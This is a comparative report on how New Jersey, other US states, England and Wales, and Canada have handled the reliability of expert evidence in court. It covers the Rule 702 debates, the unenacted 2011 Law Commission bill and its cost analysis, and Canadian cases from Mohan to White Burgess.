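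The court's evidence committee first considered the federal standard in 2000. Federal judges still disagreed about what *Daubert* meant, and the committee thought it "a mistake" to copy a standard before it was "well-defined". In 2008 the committee proposed a short addition of its own, requiring that the basis of the testimony be "generally accepted or otherwise shown to be reliable". The supreme court rejected the proposal, and its reasons are not known.

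In 2013 the court asked the committee whether unclear law was producing inconsistent rulings and drawing injury lawsuits into the state. Business and defence groups had been pressing for the federal text, and one of them submitted a law firm's count of mass injury suits over ten products. Of 29,703 suits, 27,718 (93%) came from people who lived outside the state. The committee's subcommittee pointed out that it had no comparable figures for other states where manufacturers are based, and that it could not tell whether plaintiffs came for the evidence rules, the product liability law or the juries. The subcommittee found the law clear and recommended no change. It added that the U.S. Supreme Court had decided *Daubert* under wording identical to New Jersey's, so the state's judges could already adopt the test without amending the rule.

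New Jersey's supreme court adopted the *Daubert* factors for civil cases in 2018, in litigation over the acne drug Accutane. The trial judge had excluded two of the plaintiffs' experts, which ended more than 2,000 lawsuits, according to Legal Newsline's *With millions at stake, New Jersey judges won't accept junk science*. An appeal court reversed him, but the supreme court sided with the trial judge. It adopted the factors as a guide rather than a checklist, and declined to adopt the federal and state judgments that had applied them. In *State v. Olenowski* (2023) it extended this approach to criminal cases.

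The New Jersey Defense Association, whose members include defence lawyers, insurance claims staff and companies that insure themselves, asked the committee in October 2024 to adopt the 2023 federal text. In 2026 the committee voted 16 to 5 against. Its members disagreed over several points:

- **Federal case law.** Opponents thought that federal wording would bring federal judgments with it, which the supreme court had refused to accept, and that lawyers would assume the state's earlier cases no longer counted. Supporters replied that an official comment could rule this out. A Rutgers law professor added that federal judgments might help on scientific questions New Jersey had not yet faced.
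- **Clarity.** Supporters said that judges should be able to find the test in the rule instead of searching through cases. One judge wanted the federal requirement of sufficient facts or data because it resembles New Jersey's "net opinion" rule, which bars an expert from offering a bare conclusion and which the state's text does not mention. Opponents considered the case law clear enough, and one judge thought it too early to change anything because the criminal standard was so new.
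- **The burden of proof.** A member from the public defender's office wanted a stronger rule but not the federal one. New Jersey's supreme court requires the side offering an expert to "clearly establish" reliability, while the federal text asks only whether reliability is more likely than not.

The public defender's point is the strongest of these, because the 2023 wording could lower the stated standard in New Jersey, even though defence groups promote it as a way to make judges stricter. The concern about federal cases is weaker, because the state's courts have used the *Daubert* factors since 2018 and still choose which federal judgments to follow.

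Two more members voted for a differently worded amendment, which may be why Lawyers for Civil Justice's *New Jersey business coalition comment to New Jersey Supreme Court* gives the vote as 16 to 7. The committee recommended more training for judges and lawyers. The New Jersey Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, supported the committee's decision, and the New Jersey Defense Association (2026) asked the supreme court to overrule it. The New Jersey State Bar Association (2026) took no position because its members were split. Opponents of the change expected more appeals and extra burdens on anyone offering an expert, while supporters thought the new text put existing law in one place.

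In May 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court decided *Alison Beavan v. Allergan U.S.A., Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over eye injuries, and unanimously held that trial judges must carry out the "rigorous" analysis required since the Accutane case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beavan v. Allergan USA Inc* records that a business coalition had asked the court to use the case to adopt the 2023 amendments. In July, the court replaced the official comment on the rule but left the rule itself unchanged. The new comment, *2026 Official Court Comment (July 23, 2026) on N.J.R.E. 702* (2026), sets out the reliability standard, cites the cases that created it, and repeats that New Jersey does not accept the full body of *Daubert* case law.

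### The campaign for the 2023 wording

New Jersey's defence lawyers were part of a national effort. Companies face more than half of their lawsuits in state courts, according to an in-house lawyer at the drug company GSK who co-chairs the expert evidence committee of Lawyers for Civil Justice (*LCJ’s Expert Evidence Advocacy Results in Improved Federal Practices and State Rules*). A stricter federal rule therefore leaves much of what companies see as the problem unsolved.

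The campaigners chose their words carefully. The Institute for Legal Reform (2021), which belongs to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, advised lawyers to cite "Rule 702" instead of *Daubert*, partly because some judges associate *Daubert* with "tort reform" (laws that limit injury lawsuits). Lawyers for Civil Justice runs a website called Don't Say Daubert. As the federal amendment neared completion, Bexis drafted a version for states such as Pennsylvania that would keep general acceptance and add the federal standard of proof. He and a colleague searched state judgments for references to gatekeeping, found well over 3,000, and used them to argue, state by state, that the new wording would fit the law judges already applied.

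By April 2026 nine states had adopted the 2023 wording, and Goldberg listed efforts in eleven more, including Illinois and Pennsylvania, which use general acceptance. All nine adopters already had some form of reliability test, so the campaign has not yet brought the wording to a state that still uses general acceptance. It is also uncertain how much the campaign contributed. Arizona's supreme court signed its order in August 2023, before the federal amendment took effect, and a habit of copying federal rules would explain that just as well as lobbying.

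Associations of plaintiffs' lawyers are the natural opponents of the test, but its support extends beyond business and its allies. Wisconsin's association of civil defence lawyers testified for the 2026 statute, according to MTFN's *Caleb R. Gerbitz Testifies Before the Wisconsin State Senate's Judiciary Committee*. The ACLU of Wisconsin, which rarely sides with that association, supported the same bill in *AB 458/SB 459* (2025). In Florida, the executive council of the state bar's criminal law section voted unanimously in June 2026 to promote a similar amendment, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *State Expert Evidence Rule Proposals Progress*. A rule that helps a drug company exclude a plaintiff's epidemiologist may also help a criminal defendant challenge a fingerprint examiner.

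### Looking for a pattern

Kritzer and Beckstrom (2007), in *Daubert in the States*, used event history analysis, the standard method for studying how policies spread, to investigate what led state supreme courts to adopt *Daubert*. The method treats each state in each year as a separate observation, scored 0 before the state adopts the policy and 1 in the year it does. Later years are left out. The model estimates how a state's chance of adopting in a given year varies with its characteristics.

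Kritzer and Beckstrom tested political, institutional and legal factors and found little that systematically accounted for adoption. The one relationship that stood out was that courts were less likely to adopt *Daubert* where the legislature had passed a lot of tort reform. One would expect the opposite if *Daubert* were simply another way of limiting injury lawsuits. The researchers only speculated about the cause.

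One possible explanation is that laws limiting damages took some of the pressure off the courts. Another is that business groups with allies in the legislature had less need to persuade judges. Neither has much direct evidence behind it, but the second fits what happened later in Wisconsin, Kansas and Missouri, where legislatures imposed the test after the study had appeared. A study of supreme court decisions would miss adoptions by legislation.

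The timing of the study is a further reason for caution. In *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, Mallinson and Jansa (2025) examined 83 policies that at least 42 states had adopted. They reran the same model for each policy, adding later adoptions year by year, and found that stopping early would often have led to a different conclusion. The estimated effect of having neighbours that had already adopted a policy varied widely until about twenty states had adopted it, and its statistical significance was unstable for longer. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, the effect was not significant with 30 adopters, became significant, stopped being significant at 40 and was significant again at 48.

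By 2003, twenty-seven states had adopted *Daubert* on a loose definition and nine on a strict one. The loose count is past the point at which Mallinson and Jansa's estimates stabilised, but the strict count is well short of it. The tort reform result could therefore depend on the definition of adoption as well as on when the study ended. Mallinson and Jansa tested the influence of neighbouring and ideologically similar states, not tort reform, but they warn that the effects of a state's internal politics also change as a policy spreads.

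The finding that little predicted adoption is easier to believe, at least for the 1990s, because the judgments suggest a reason. A court that adopts the test because its state's rule has the same wording as the federal one will do so whether the state is rich or poor, Republican or Democratic. The date then depends largely on when a suitable case arrives. Legislatures and organised campaigns played a larger part after 2010, and a study of those years might well find that politics mattered more.

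## Why was the English Law Commission's bill never enacted, and what replaced it?

American states chose among several reliability tests, while England and Wales had to decide whether to adopt one at all. In 2011 the Law Commission published a bill that would have required judges in criminal trials to check the reliability of doubtful expert evidence before the jury heard it. Most of the judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers it consulted supported such a test, and ministers agreed that unreliable experts were a problem. But in 2013 the government declined to introduce the bill because it could not be sure that the savings would cover the costs. Judges received most of the bill's contents as guidance instead.

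### The common law and four convictions

According to the Law Commission's *Expert Evidence in Criminal Proceedings in England and Wales* (2011), an expert's opinion had to meet four requirements that judges had developed case by case. The subject had to lie outside the jury's ordinary knowledge, the witness had to have relevant expertise and be able to give impartial evidence, and the evidence had to meet a threshold of reliability. Courts applied these requirements leniently. In 2008 the High Court said that whether a witness was a good expert was "neither here nor there" when deciding if he could testify. To meet the reliability threshold, a field only had to be "sufficiently well-established to pass the ordinary tests of relevance and reliability". In *Reed* (2009), a case about DNA, the Court of Appeal confirmed that judges should exclude scientific evidence with too weak a basis, but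 it said there was no "enhanced test" and gave judges no method for telling weak evidence from strong. The Commission called this approach laissez-faire.

Four appeals made the case for reform, including that of Sally Clark, a solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one death, about 1 in 8,500, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. If, for example, a family that had lost one baby had a 1 in 100 chance of losing another, two deaths would occur in about 1 family in 850,000, or 85 times as often as he said. The report he took his data from warned that it did not account for such family factors. Even a correct figure would not have given the chance that Clark was innocent, since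 mothers very rarely murder two babies either. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003 for other reasons, but said that the statistic would probably have been a separate ground for quashing them if her lawyers had argued it fully.

Angela Cannings was convicted of murdering two infant sons because experts held that two or more unexplained infant deaths in one family meant murder. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions after hearing evidence of a possible genetic cause. The largest follow-up study of cot-death families had also concluded that a second unexpected death is usually natural. *Harris and others* (2005) concerned a theory that three injuries inside a baby's skull were enough to prove an assault. The theory was based on a small amount of poor data, yet prosecutors had won murder convictions with little other evidence.

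In the fourth case, an expert was "absolutely convinced" that Mark Dallagher had left an ear-print on a murder victim's window. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial in 2002, and DNA from the print later showed that it was not his. The lenient test about well-established fields comes from the 2002 judgment.

The Commission believed that its bill would almost certainly have prevented the problems in all four cases, but several people it consulted doubted this. Theodore Essex, an American judge, pointed out that statistics were obviously outside a paediatrician's expertise, so a judge who enforced the existing rule on expertise could have kept the 1 in 73 million figure from the jury. Dallagher's case is better evidence for a new test. The witnesses against him were specialists in comparing ear-prints, but a judge would still have needed to check whether the comparison worked.

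### How judges softened the proposal

In March 2005 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Forensic Science on Trial*, which called for a gatekeeping test built on *Daubert*. The Law Commission then consulted from April to July 2009 on a test modelled on the American Rule 702. Under its proposal, expert evidence had to rest on sound principles, apply them properly to the facts and reach a conclusion that they supported.

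The proposal had broad support from a committee of senior judges, the Council of Circuit Judges, the Crown Prosecution Service, the Law Society and the Criminal Bar Association, which blamed the existing law for "a significant number of miscarriages of justice". The Commission's summary, *Expert Evidence Consultation Responses*, and its final report record the objections. The Academy of Experts thought that courts should simply enforce the rules they had. The Forensic Science Service, then the state-owned laboratory, doubted that judges could learn enough science and feared repeated challenges to the same techniques. Alec Samuels, a barrister, thought the test would favour conventional opinion and shut out experts with new minority views. The Better Trials Unit, a government office for criminal justice reform, feared delays and extra cost, and the Legal Services Commission, which ran legal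 aid, expected to pay for longer reports and hearings.

The senior judges supported the test but did not want to apply it in every case. The Commission had originally suggested that judges could accept well-established theories without proof, under the doctrine of judicial notice. Some academics objected that this would make the test too easy to avoid. Tony Ward, a law lecturer at Hull, warned that forensic methods might survive "because they have always been relied upon", and William O'Brian of Warwick asked the Commission to make the bill hard for courts to evade. The Commission sided mostly with the judges. It wrote that government, Parliament and the judiciary would have little enthusiasm for a test that brought substantial costs and delays.

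The final bill presumed that expert opinion was reliable. The judge would apply the reliability test only after a reasoned challenge or on their own initiative, which is what the official summaries mean by a test for "appropriate cases". This compromise was sensible for the thousands of routine opinions that nobody disputes, but it would have worked worst on old but untested methods, because neither the judge nor a poorly funded defence would have much reason to suspect them.

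### What the bill required

The Criminal Evidence (Experts) Bill had a two-part core test. An expert's opinion had to be soundly based, and its strength had to be warranted by the grounds for it. The bill gave five examples of opinions that would fail: those that rely on a hypothesis without enough scrutiny, an unjustifiable assumption, flawed data, a method that the expert carried out badly or that did not suit the case, or a conclusion that does not follow. A schedule then listed eight more detailed things for the judge to consider:

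- the extent and quality of the data, and the validity of the methods used to collect them
- whether the expert explains how safe any inference is
- whether the expert takes account of the margin of uncertainty in a test or measurement
- whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and what they thought of it
- how far the opinion draws on material outside the expert's own field
- how complete the expert's information was
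- where the opinion falls in the range of expert views, and why the expert prefers it
- whether the expert followed established practice, or explained any departure from it

The second half of the core test matters most because it ties reliability to how much the expert claims. In *Expert evidence and the Law Commission*, Ward (2013) explained that a judge might exclude an ear-print examiner who claimed certainty, yet admit the same examiner's cautious opinion as support for other strong evidence. Ward expected judges to use the bill mainly to edit opinions. Gary Edmond and Andrew Roberts saw this as a serious weakness and wanted prosecutors to show "demonstrable reliability" before a jury heard an expert. Ward replied that no other kind of evidence has to meet such a high standard, and that it would exclude relevant evidence that could contribute to a compelling case. But a judge who edits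 an opinion still needs an error rate to decide how strongly the expert may speak, and many methods have none.

Once the presumption no longer applied, the side offering the expert had to show that the opinion was reliable enough, even if that side was the defence. Paul Roberts, a law professor at Nottingham, questioned this because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a defence opinion with a 49% chance of being valid might be enough to create a doubt. The Commission answered that the presumption of innocence doesn't entitle anyone to mislead a jury with unreliable evidence. Roberts's argument is sound if jurors would give such an opinion only the weight it deserved, but the Commission proposed the bill because it doubted that they could.

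Appeal judges would have reviewed the ruling as a legal judgment, without the deference that *Joiner* requires. The bill would also have let a Crown Court judge appoint an independent expert, chosen from a panel's shortlist, to help with very complex evidence.

### What it would have cost

In the impact assessment attached to its report, the Commission used an estimate that 8,546 experts had given evidence in the criminal courts in 2009, 6,410 of them in the Crown Court, where juries sit, and the rest in magistrates' courts, which hear less serious cases. It assumed that 5% of the opinions in the Crown Court, and 2% of those in magistrates' courts, might fail the test. It also assumed that lawyers would still offer a fifth of these opinions and would challenge 1% of the reliable ones. That made about 125 extra hearings a year, costing just under £1 million in total, at roughly £8,600 for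 a day in the Crown Court and £3,800 for half a day before magistrates.

The savings came mainly from avoided trials. If a party lost an essential expert, prosecutors might drop the case or the defendant might plead guilty, and the Commission assumed that this would prevent about 90 trials a year. Its best estimate for the whole package over ten years, at present values, was £22.2 million in costs and £25.7 million in benefits.

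The Commission did not publish a total for each part of the package, so the totals below are sums of the figures in its tables. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Best estimate over ten years | Costs | Benefits | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability test, including extra hearings and appeals | £8.3m | £19.1m | +£10.9m |
| New disclosure duties and meetings of experts led by a judge | £13.8m | £6.4m | −£7.3m |
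| Court-appointed experts | £0.1m | £0.2m | +£0.1m |
| Whole package | £22.2m | £25.7m | +£3.6m |

On these figures, the test would have saved about twice what it cost. The expensive item was a separate proposal for judges to chair meetings between opposing experts, which would have cost £13.3 million. Judges could already order experts to meet without a judge present, so the government could have made the reform cheaper by dropping that proposal and keeping the test.

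The best estimate, however, is the middle of a very wide range. With no extra hearings, the package would have saved £16.6 million. With more challenges and three-day Crown Court hearings, it would have lost £45.4 million, about £32 million of it from the test alone. The Commission varied the length of hearings and the number of challenges and abandoned trials, but not its assumption that 5% of Crown Court opinions were unreliable, on which the savings depended.

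The assessment also left out the benefit of preventing wrongful convictions, which was the bill's main purpose. The Commission put the cost of one wrongful conviction at £123,548 or more, but it did not know how many the bill would prevent, so it counted none. At that cost, the bill would have had to prevent about 44 a year to cover the loss in the worst case, and nobody could show whether it would.

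### Why the government said no

The bill needed a minister, or a member of Parliament with government support, to introduce it and find time for it. Two years after the Commission reported, the government was still "considering its response", and Ward attributed the delay to worry about cost. In *The Government's response to the Law Commission report*, published on 21 November 2013, the UK Government shared the Commission's concern and recognised that the test could reduce the risk of unsafe convictions. But it saw "no robust estimate of the size of the problem", either in the number of cases with unreliable experts or in the number of convictions that courts later quashed. It said the new test would require extra hearings "without sufficient reliably predictable savings" to pay for them. Because money was short, ministers concluded that they could not implement the proposals in full "at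 this time".

This is a reasonable budgeting argument, because the courts and the legal aid fund would have had to pay for hearings from the first year, while the savings depended on guesses about how lawyers would behave. It is less persuasive on other points. For example, the courts service was "very concerned" about the cost of the panel for choosing independent experts, although the Commission's best estimate for the panel and its experts was about £13,000 a year.

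The same complaint about missing evidence had come up in 2009, when the Medical Defence Union, which defends doctors, said there were no "hard data" to justify reform. The Commission admitted that the problem was very difficult to quantify. Nobody centrally recorded how often courts heard experts, let alone how often they wrongly admitted one. The known cases came to light partly by luck, through DNA on the window in Dallagher and a large new study in Cannings. A person convicted on an equally bad opinion, in a field where nobody later did the research, would not appear in any count, so there is good reason to expect the true number to be higher than the known one, though it is unclear by how much.

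The procedure for making law also favoured inaction. A new American evidence rule takes effect unless Congress intervenes, but the English reform needed Parliament to pass it, and Parliament did not act. The Commission could win over most of the legal profession and still fail, because it needed the agreement of the department that would have had to pay for the reform.

### The 2014 substitute

Ministers turned instead to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a body of judges, lawyers and others that writes the rules for running criminal cases. The committee can regulate procedure but cannot change the law on what evidence is admissible. The government admitted that new procedural rules would "fall short" of a reliability test.

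Since the new rules took effect in October 2014, an expert's report has had to include any information the court may need to decide whether the opinion is reliable enough to admit. The Lord Chief Justice issued a practice direction, a form of official guidance for courts, alongside the rules. It reproduces the bill's eight factors almost word for word and turns the five examples of failure into a list of flaws that judges should look out for. Its only legal basis is the observation that nothing in the common law prevents a judge from considering factors like those the Law Commission proposed. It encourages courts "actively to enquire into such factors".

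The bill would have required a judge who saw signs of unreliability to apply the test, and to exclude the opinion if the side offering the expert could not meet it. The practice direction only encourages judges to consider the same factors, and they may still fall back on the older common law test. The direction quotes that test from *Dlugosz* (2013), another DNA case, under which the jury hears the opposing views if the evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. The bill's rule on appeals and its panel of independent experts were dropped.

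Ward had already argued that the loss of the statute might not matter much. Judges could already exclude prosecution evidence that was more prejudicial than useful, and could use that power to reach "very similar results" to the bill if they wanted to. He doubted that they wanted to, and knew of no English appeal judgment holding that a trial judge should have used this power to exclude an expert.

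Early signals from the Court of Appeal were encouraging. Sir Brian Leveson, one of the most senior criminal judges, had said in a 2010 speech that the law on expert evidence was unsatisfactory and needed reform. In *R v H* (2014), decided shortly before the new rules took effect, he called for "a new and more rigorous approach" from advocates and courts. There is much less evidence of what trial judges have done since, because pre-trial rulings are rarely published and acquittals do not produce defence appeals. Alghrani and Bennett, in *Expert Evidence in Criminal Law*, argue that the requirement of sufficient reliability is still a flexible and often permissive threshold that depends too heavily on the judge's discretion and on cross-examination. Their evidence is a close reading of one prosecution and the legal framework, which can show that the guidance allows a permissive approach but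 not how common that approach is.

England's uptake on paper is only partial, because the guidance lists the factors but does not require judges to exclude evidence that fails them. Uptake in practice is uncertain.

### The Forensic Science Regulator

Several forensic bodies had told the Commission in 2009 that its focus was wrong. LGC Forensics, a private laboratory company, preferred to have scientists and their methods validated and accredited before a case reached court. Gary Pugh, then head of forensic services at the Metropolitan Police, wanted more attention to the organisations experts work in. The Commission wanted these safeguards as well as a reliability test in court. It noted that when American scientists recommended better laboratory standards, also in 2009, their country's judges already had a reliability test.

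Parliament eventually gave the Forensic Science Regulator legal powers over forensic laboratories. The government had created the post in 2007 to set quality standards, but the regulator could not enforce them. After the government closed the loss-making Forensic Science Service in 2012, police forces relied on private companies and their own laboratories, and in 2019 a House of Lords committee called for the regulator to have statutory powers. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, which began as a bill from the opposition MP Darren Jones, granted these powers. The regulator can investigate work that may put a trial at risk, order a provider to fix the problem or stop work, and ask the High Court to enforce the order.

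The regulator's statutory code of practice came into force in October 2023. It requires providers of the activities it covers to validate their methods, and many of them must hold outside accreditation. A breach does not make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account. The code therefore gives judges an outside check made before the trial, which the 2014 guidance did not.

The code mainly covers laboratory, crime scene and digital work, such as DNA profiling and fingerprint comparison. It does not cover the kind of evidence that started the debate, which came from doctors interpreting a death or an injury in the *Clark*, *Cannings* and *Harris* cases. Laboratory accreditation would not have tested the belief that repeated cot deaths mean murder.

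### The Letby convictions

That kind of medical opinion was central to the trial of Lucy Letby, a neonatal nurse at the Countess of Chester Hospital. In August 2023, after a ten-month trial, a jury convicted her of murdering seven babies and of seven counts of attempted murder. It acquitted her on two counts and could not agree on six. A second jury convicted her of another attempted murder in 2024. She is serving 15 whole-life terms and has always denied harming any of the babies.

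Nobody saw Letby attack a child. Prosecution experts told the jury that she had injected air into babies' veins and stomachs, poisoned them with insulin, overfed them with milk and injured them physically. The rest of the case against her, as Alghrani and Bennett summarise it, was her presence on the unit when babies collapsed, allegedly falsified medical notes, internet searches for the families, and items found at her home, including confidential handover sheets and a note reading "I am evil, I did this". Letby gave innocent explanations for these. Her lawyers had obtained several expert reports, but they called no medical expert, and their only witness besides Letby was a hospital plumber.

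In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused Lucy Letby permission to appeal. One of her grounds was that the judge should have told the jury to disregard Dr Dewi Evans, a retired paediatrician and the lead prosecution expert. The court held that he was well qualified and that any bias was for the jury to assess. She also offered new evidence from Dr Shoo Lee, co-author of a 1989 paper on air in the blood vessels of newborn babies. Her lawyers argued that the prosecution experts had stretched the paper by using skin discolouration to diagnose deliberate injections of air. The judges found no reasonable explanation for the defence's failure to call this evidence at trial, and held that it gave no ground for allowing the appeal.

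In February 2025 an international panel of fourteen specialists, led by Lee, announced that it had reviewed all seventeen babies' cases and found natural causes or poor care in each. Letby's lawyers submitted the panel's report to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which can refer convictions to the Court of Appeal if there is a real possibility that they would not be upheld. The panel worked from material supplied by her lawyers, and no court has tested its conclusions.

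How far the 2011 bill would have changed the trial is guesswork. On bias, the judge would have had to exclude Evans's evidence if there was a significant risk that he had not been objective, unless the interests of justice required it. The judge would have decided that question himself, though he might well have reached the same answer. On the air injections, the bill's factors would have led him to ask how much data supported the diagnosis, but the 2014 practice direction already invited that question. The bill also relied on a reasoned challenge, which the defence could have made using its expert reports. Alghrani and Bennett doubt that a formal test is enough, pointing to American experience with *Daubert*. They propose a proportionate review of reliability before trial, more structured reasoning from judges, and better scientific training for them.

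The convictions stand, and the CCRC had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Hits Radio's *'One specific aspect' of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* quotes the Metropolitan Police as saying that the CCRC directed the force on 17 July 2026 to make inquiries into one aspect of the original investigation, and that a formal investigation began on 21 August. The station understands that officers are examining an email from a key prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that Letby's lawyers asked for an urgent review in November, alleging that they had not been told of safety concerns about another prosecution expert's clinical work. No court has ruled on the allegation. The public inquiry into the hospital, which took the convictions as its starting point,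 reported in September 2026. CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* reports that the inquiry's chair found a "complete failure" to protect the babies.

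## How did Canada get a reliability test without legislation?

Canadian judges wrote the test, so unlike the English bill, it didn't need ministers to fund it or Parliament to pass it. The Supreme Court of Canada developed it in four main appeals between 1994 and 2015, and other courts had to follow each ruling immediately. But a party has to prove reliability in advance only when the science is new, disputed or put to a new use.

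### Four conditions, then four factors

The Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Mohan* in 1994, ten months after *Daubert*. Prosecutors had charged a doctor with sexually assaulting four teenage patients. His lawyers wanted a psychiatrist to testify that the culprit belonged to a distinctive group, such as paedophiles, and that the doctor lacked the group's characteristics. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude this opinion because scientists had not yet developed a standard profile to compare the doctor with.

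The judges set four conditions for expert evidence. It must be relevant, it must be necessary to help the judge or jury, no other rule may exclude it, and the expert must be properly qualified. Necessity is a higher bar than the American requirement that the evidence help, and the Court later stressed that helpfulness was not enough. A judge may also refuse evidence that meets all four conditions if it would do the trial more harm than good. For a new scientific theory or technique, Justice Sopinka required "special scrutiny" to see whether it met a basic threshold of reliability, but he did not tell judges how to measure it.

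The Supreme Court of Canada set out criteria for judging reliability in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000). A man accused of sexually abusing two small boys in his care offered the opinion of Édouard Beltrami, a psychiatrist. Beltrami had given him several tests, including one that records physical signs of arousal, and concluded that he did not have the serious sexual disorder the culprit probably had. Justice Binnie rejected the *Frye* test and borrowed the *Daubert* factors, which he grouped into four.

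Clinics used the arousal test to follow the progress of patients with a known disorder. Beltrami used it to rule out a man who denied having one. The Court held that a test reliable enough for therapy may not be reliable enough to rule out a suspect. A respected method may have no track record on the question before a court. If a test misses the disorder in half the people who have it, for example, a doctor may still learn something from repeated results, but a single negative result does little to clear a suspect.

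The Court also told judges to examine expert evidence when a party offers it, rather than admit it and treat its weaknesses only as a matter of weight. Like the US Supreme Court in *Joiner*, it said that appeal courts should defer to the trial judge's ruling. The Court kept out defence experts in both *Mohan* and *J.-L.J.*, so the first defendants affected by the Canadian test lost evidence.

### Hypnosis

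The third case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Trochym* (2007), helped a defendant. A jury had convicted Stephen Trochym of murdering his girlfriend in the early hours of a Wednesday in 1992. Someone had moved her body eight to twelve hours later. A neighbour first told police that she had seen Trochym leave the apartment on Thursday afternoon. After undergoing hypnosis at the request of police, she said it was Wednesday afternoon, which fitted the theory that he had gone back to rearrange the scene.

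The trial judge admitted her new account because the hypnotist had largely followed a set of guidelines, such as recording the session and avoiding leading questions. He left its weight to the jury, but the jury never learned about the hypnosis or her earlier statement. Trochym's lawyers feared that jurors would put too much faith in a hypnotically refreshed memory, so they agreed not to raise the change in her story if the prosecution did not mention the hypnosis. The jurors therefore lacked the information they needed to judge the reliability of her account.

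Before this case, Canadian courts had generally admitted such testimony if the judge found it reliable enough, according to York University's *The Taint of Post-Hypnosis Evidence and the Fallibility of Memory* (2007). Justice Deschamps, writing for five of the nine judges, applied the four factors instead. Researchers had studied hypnosis and published a great deal about it, but its error rate was a problem. Experts on both sides agreed that hypnotised people recall more details, some true and some false, and nobody could tell which were which. Hypnotised people also tend to become more confident in their memories, whether or not they are accurate. The majority ruled that testimony on topics covered under hypnosis is inadmissible unless the side offering it can show otherwise, and the Court ordered a new trial.

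The guidelines came from American cases of 1980, including one in New Jersey that relied heavily on the expert Martin Orne. Orne later warned that courts should never allow testimony based on hypnotically induced memories, and in 2006 New Jersey abandoned its rule. The majority concluded from this that the "admissibility of scientific evidence is not frozen in time", and that judges must therefore re-examine an accepted technique when someone challenges its assumptions.

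Three judges dissented, objecting that Trochym had challenged the old rule only on appeal and had produced no expert evidence directly explaining why courts should abandon it. They were right that a trial is a better place than an appeal to examine a scientific method. But three experts had already testified before the trial judge, and their agreement that hypnosis produces false details gave the majority most of the evidence it needed to abandon the rule.

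### Charles Smith and the Goudge inquiry

Weeks after *Trochym*, Ontario opened a public inquiry into Charles Smith, a pathologist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. For years he had been the province's leading expert on suspicious child deaths, although he had no formal training in forensic pathology. Outside specialists reviewed 45 of his cases and disagreed with his conclusions in 20, at least 12 of which had ended in convictions. In another case, he attributed a seven-year-old girl's wounds to a stabbing, and prosecutors charged her mother with murder. They dropped the charge in 2001 after other experts concluded that a dog had attacked the girl. Smith told the inquiry that early in his career he had thought his role was to support the prosecution.

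*Mohan* had done little to stop him. Courts accepted that he was qualified, and they did not apply the special scrutiny reserved for new science because pathology was not new. In a research paper for the inquiry, the legal scholar Gary Edmond argued for excluding unreliable evidence altogether, partly to spare defence lawyers long technical cross-examinations and the search for rebuttal experts. That argument is strongest for defendants who cannot afford an expert.

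Stephen Goudge, the appeal judge who led the inquiry, published 169 recommendations in October 2008. He urged trial judges to define each expert's field and keep the witness within it, and to exclude scientific evidence that lacks threshold reliability, whether or not the science is novel. He said they should assess the reliability of the witness, the field and the particular opinion when deciding whether to exclude evidence. He also wanted more training for judges in scientific method.

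Ontario's legislature acted quickly on the recommendations about institutions, passing a law in 2009 that created a provincial forensic pathology service, a register of approved pathologists and an oversight council. The National Judicial Institute, which trains judges, published a science manual for them in 2013. But nobody could order judges to carry out the recommendation about novelty, because the Supreme Court's precedents bound them. The Court's next major ruling on experts adopted only part of that recommendation.

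Problems with expert evidence went beyond Smith. A 1998 report had blamed flawed forensic science for the wrongful murder conviction of Guy Paul Morin. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Forensic Evidence and Expert Testimony* describes a 2006 inquiry that examined three discredited murder convictions in Newfoundland and told the police there to adopt a policy for obtaining independent expertise.

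### Independence and the two-step inquiry

The Supreme Court of Canada's 2015 decision in *WBLI v. Abbott and Haliburton*, usually called *White Burgess*, arose from a negligence suit by shareholders against their company's former auditors. The shareholders sued after another firm, Grant Thornton, found problems in the auditors' work. They then hired a partner from a different Grant Thornton office as their expert. The auditors argued that she could not be impartial because her firm might be liable if the court rejected its approach.

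The Court held that experts owe the court a duty to be fair, objective and non-partisan, and that an expert who is unable or unwilling to meet it is not properly qualified. This made independence part of admissibility. The standard is fairly lenient, since an expert normally need only accept the duty under oath or in writing. If the other side shows a realistic concern, the party offering the expert must prove that the expert can meet the duty, but judges should exclude the evidence at this stage only in very clear cases. An onlooker's possible suspicion of bias is irrelevant. The Court allowed the accountant to testify. The English Law Commission's bill was stricter on this point.

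*White Burgess* also organized the earlier cases into a two-step test. At the first step, the party offering the evidence must satisfy the four *Mohan* conditions and, if the opinion rests on "novel or contested science or science used for a novel purpose", show that the science is reliable for that purpose. At the second step, the judge weighs the benefits of the evidence against its risks, such as confusion, delay and jurors who defer to the expert. The judge considers reliability at this step for every kind of expert, but only as one factor among several.

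### One gang expert, two appeals

The two-step structure came from Ontario's Court of Appeal, in the prosecution of Warren Abbey for a gang murder in Toronto. Abbey got a teardrop tattoo on his face months after the killing. Mark Totten, a sociologist who studied street gangs, would have testified that a teardrop meant the wearer had lost a relative or fellow gang member, had been to prison, or had killed a rival. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary of the case, only the last meaning could apply to Abbey. The trial judge excluded Totten's opinion in February 2007, partly because it did poorly on the *Daubert* factors, and the jury acquitted Abbey the next month.

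In 2009 the appeal court ordered a new trial. Justice Doherty reasoned that error rates and similar factors suit laboratory science better than research based on interviews. He told judges to ask instead whether the expert had recorded the data accurately, used methods that others in the field accept, and explained the reasoning clearly enough for a jury to criticise it. These are sensible questions to ask about a sociologist's evidence. Totten testified at the second trial, and in 2011 the jury convicted Abbey.

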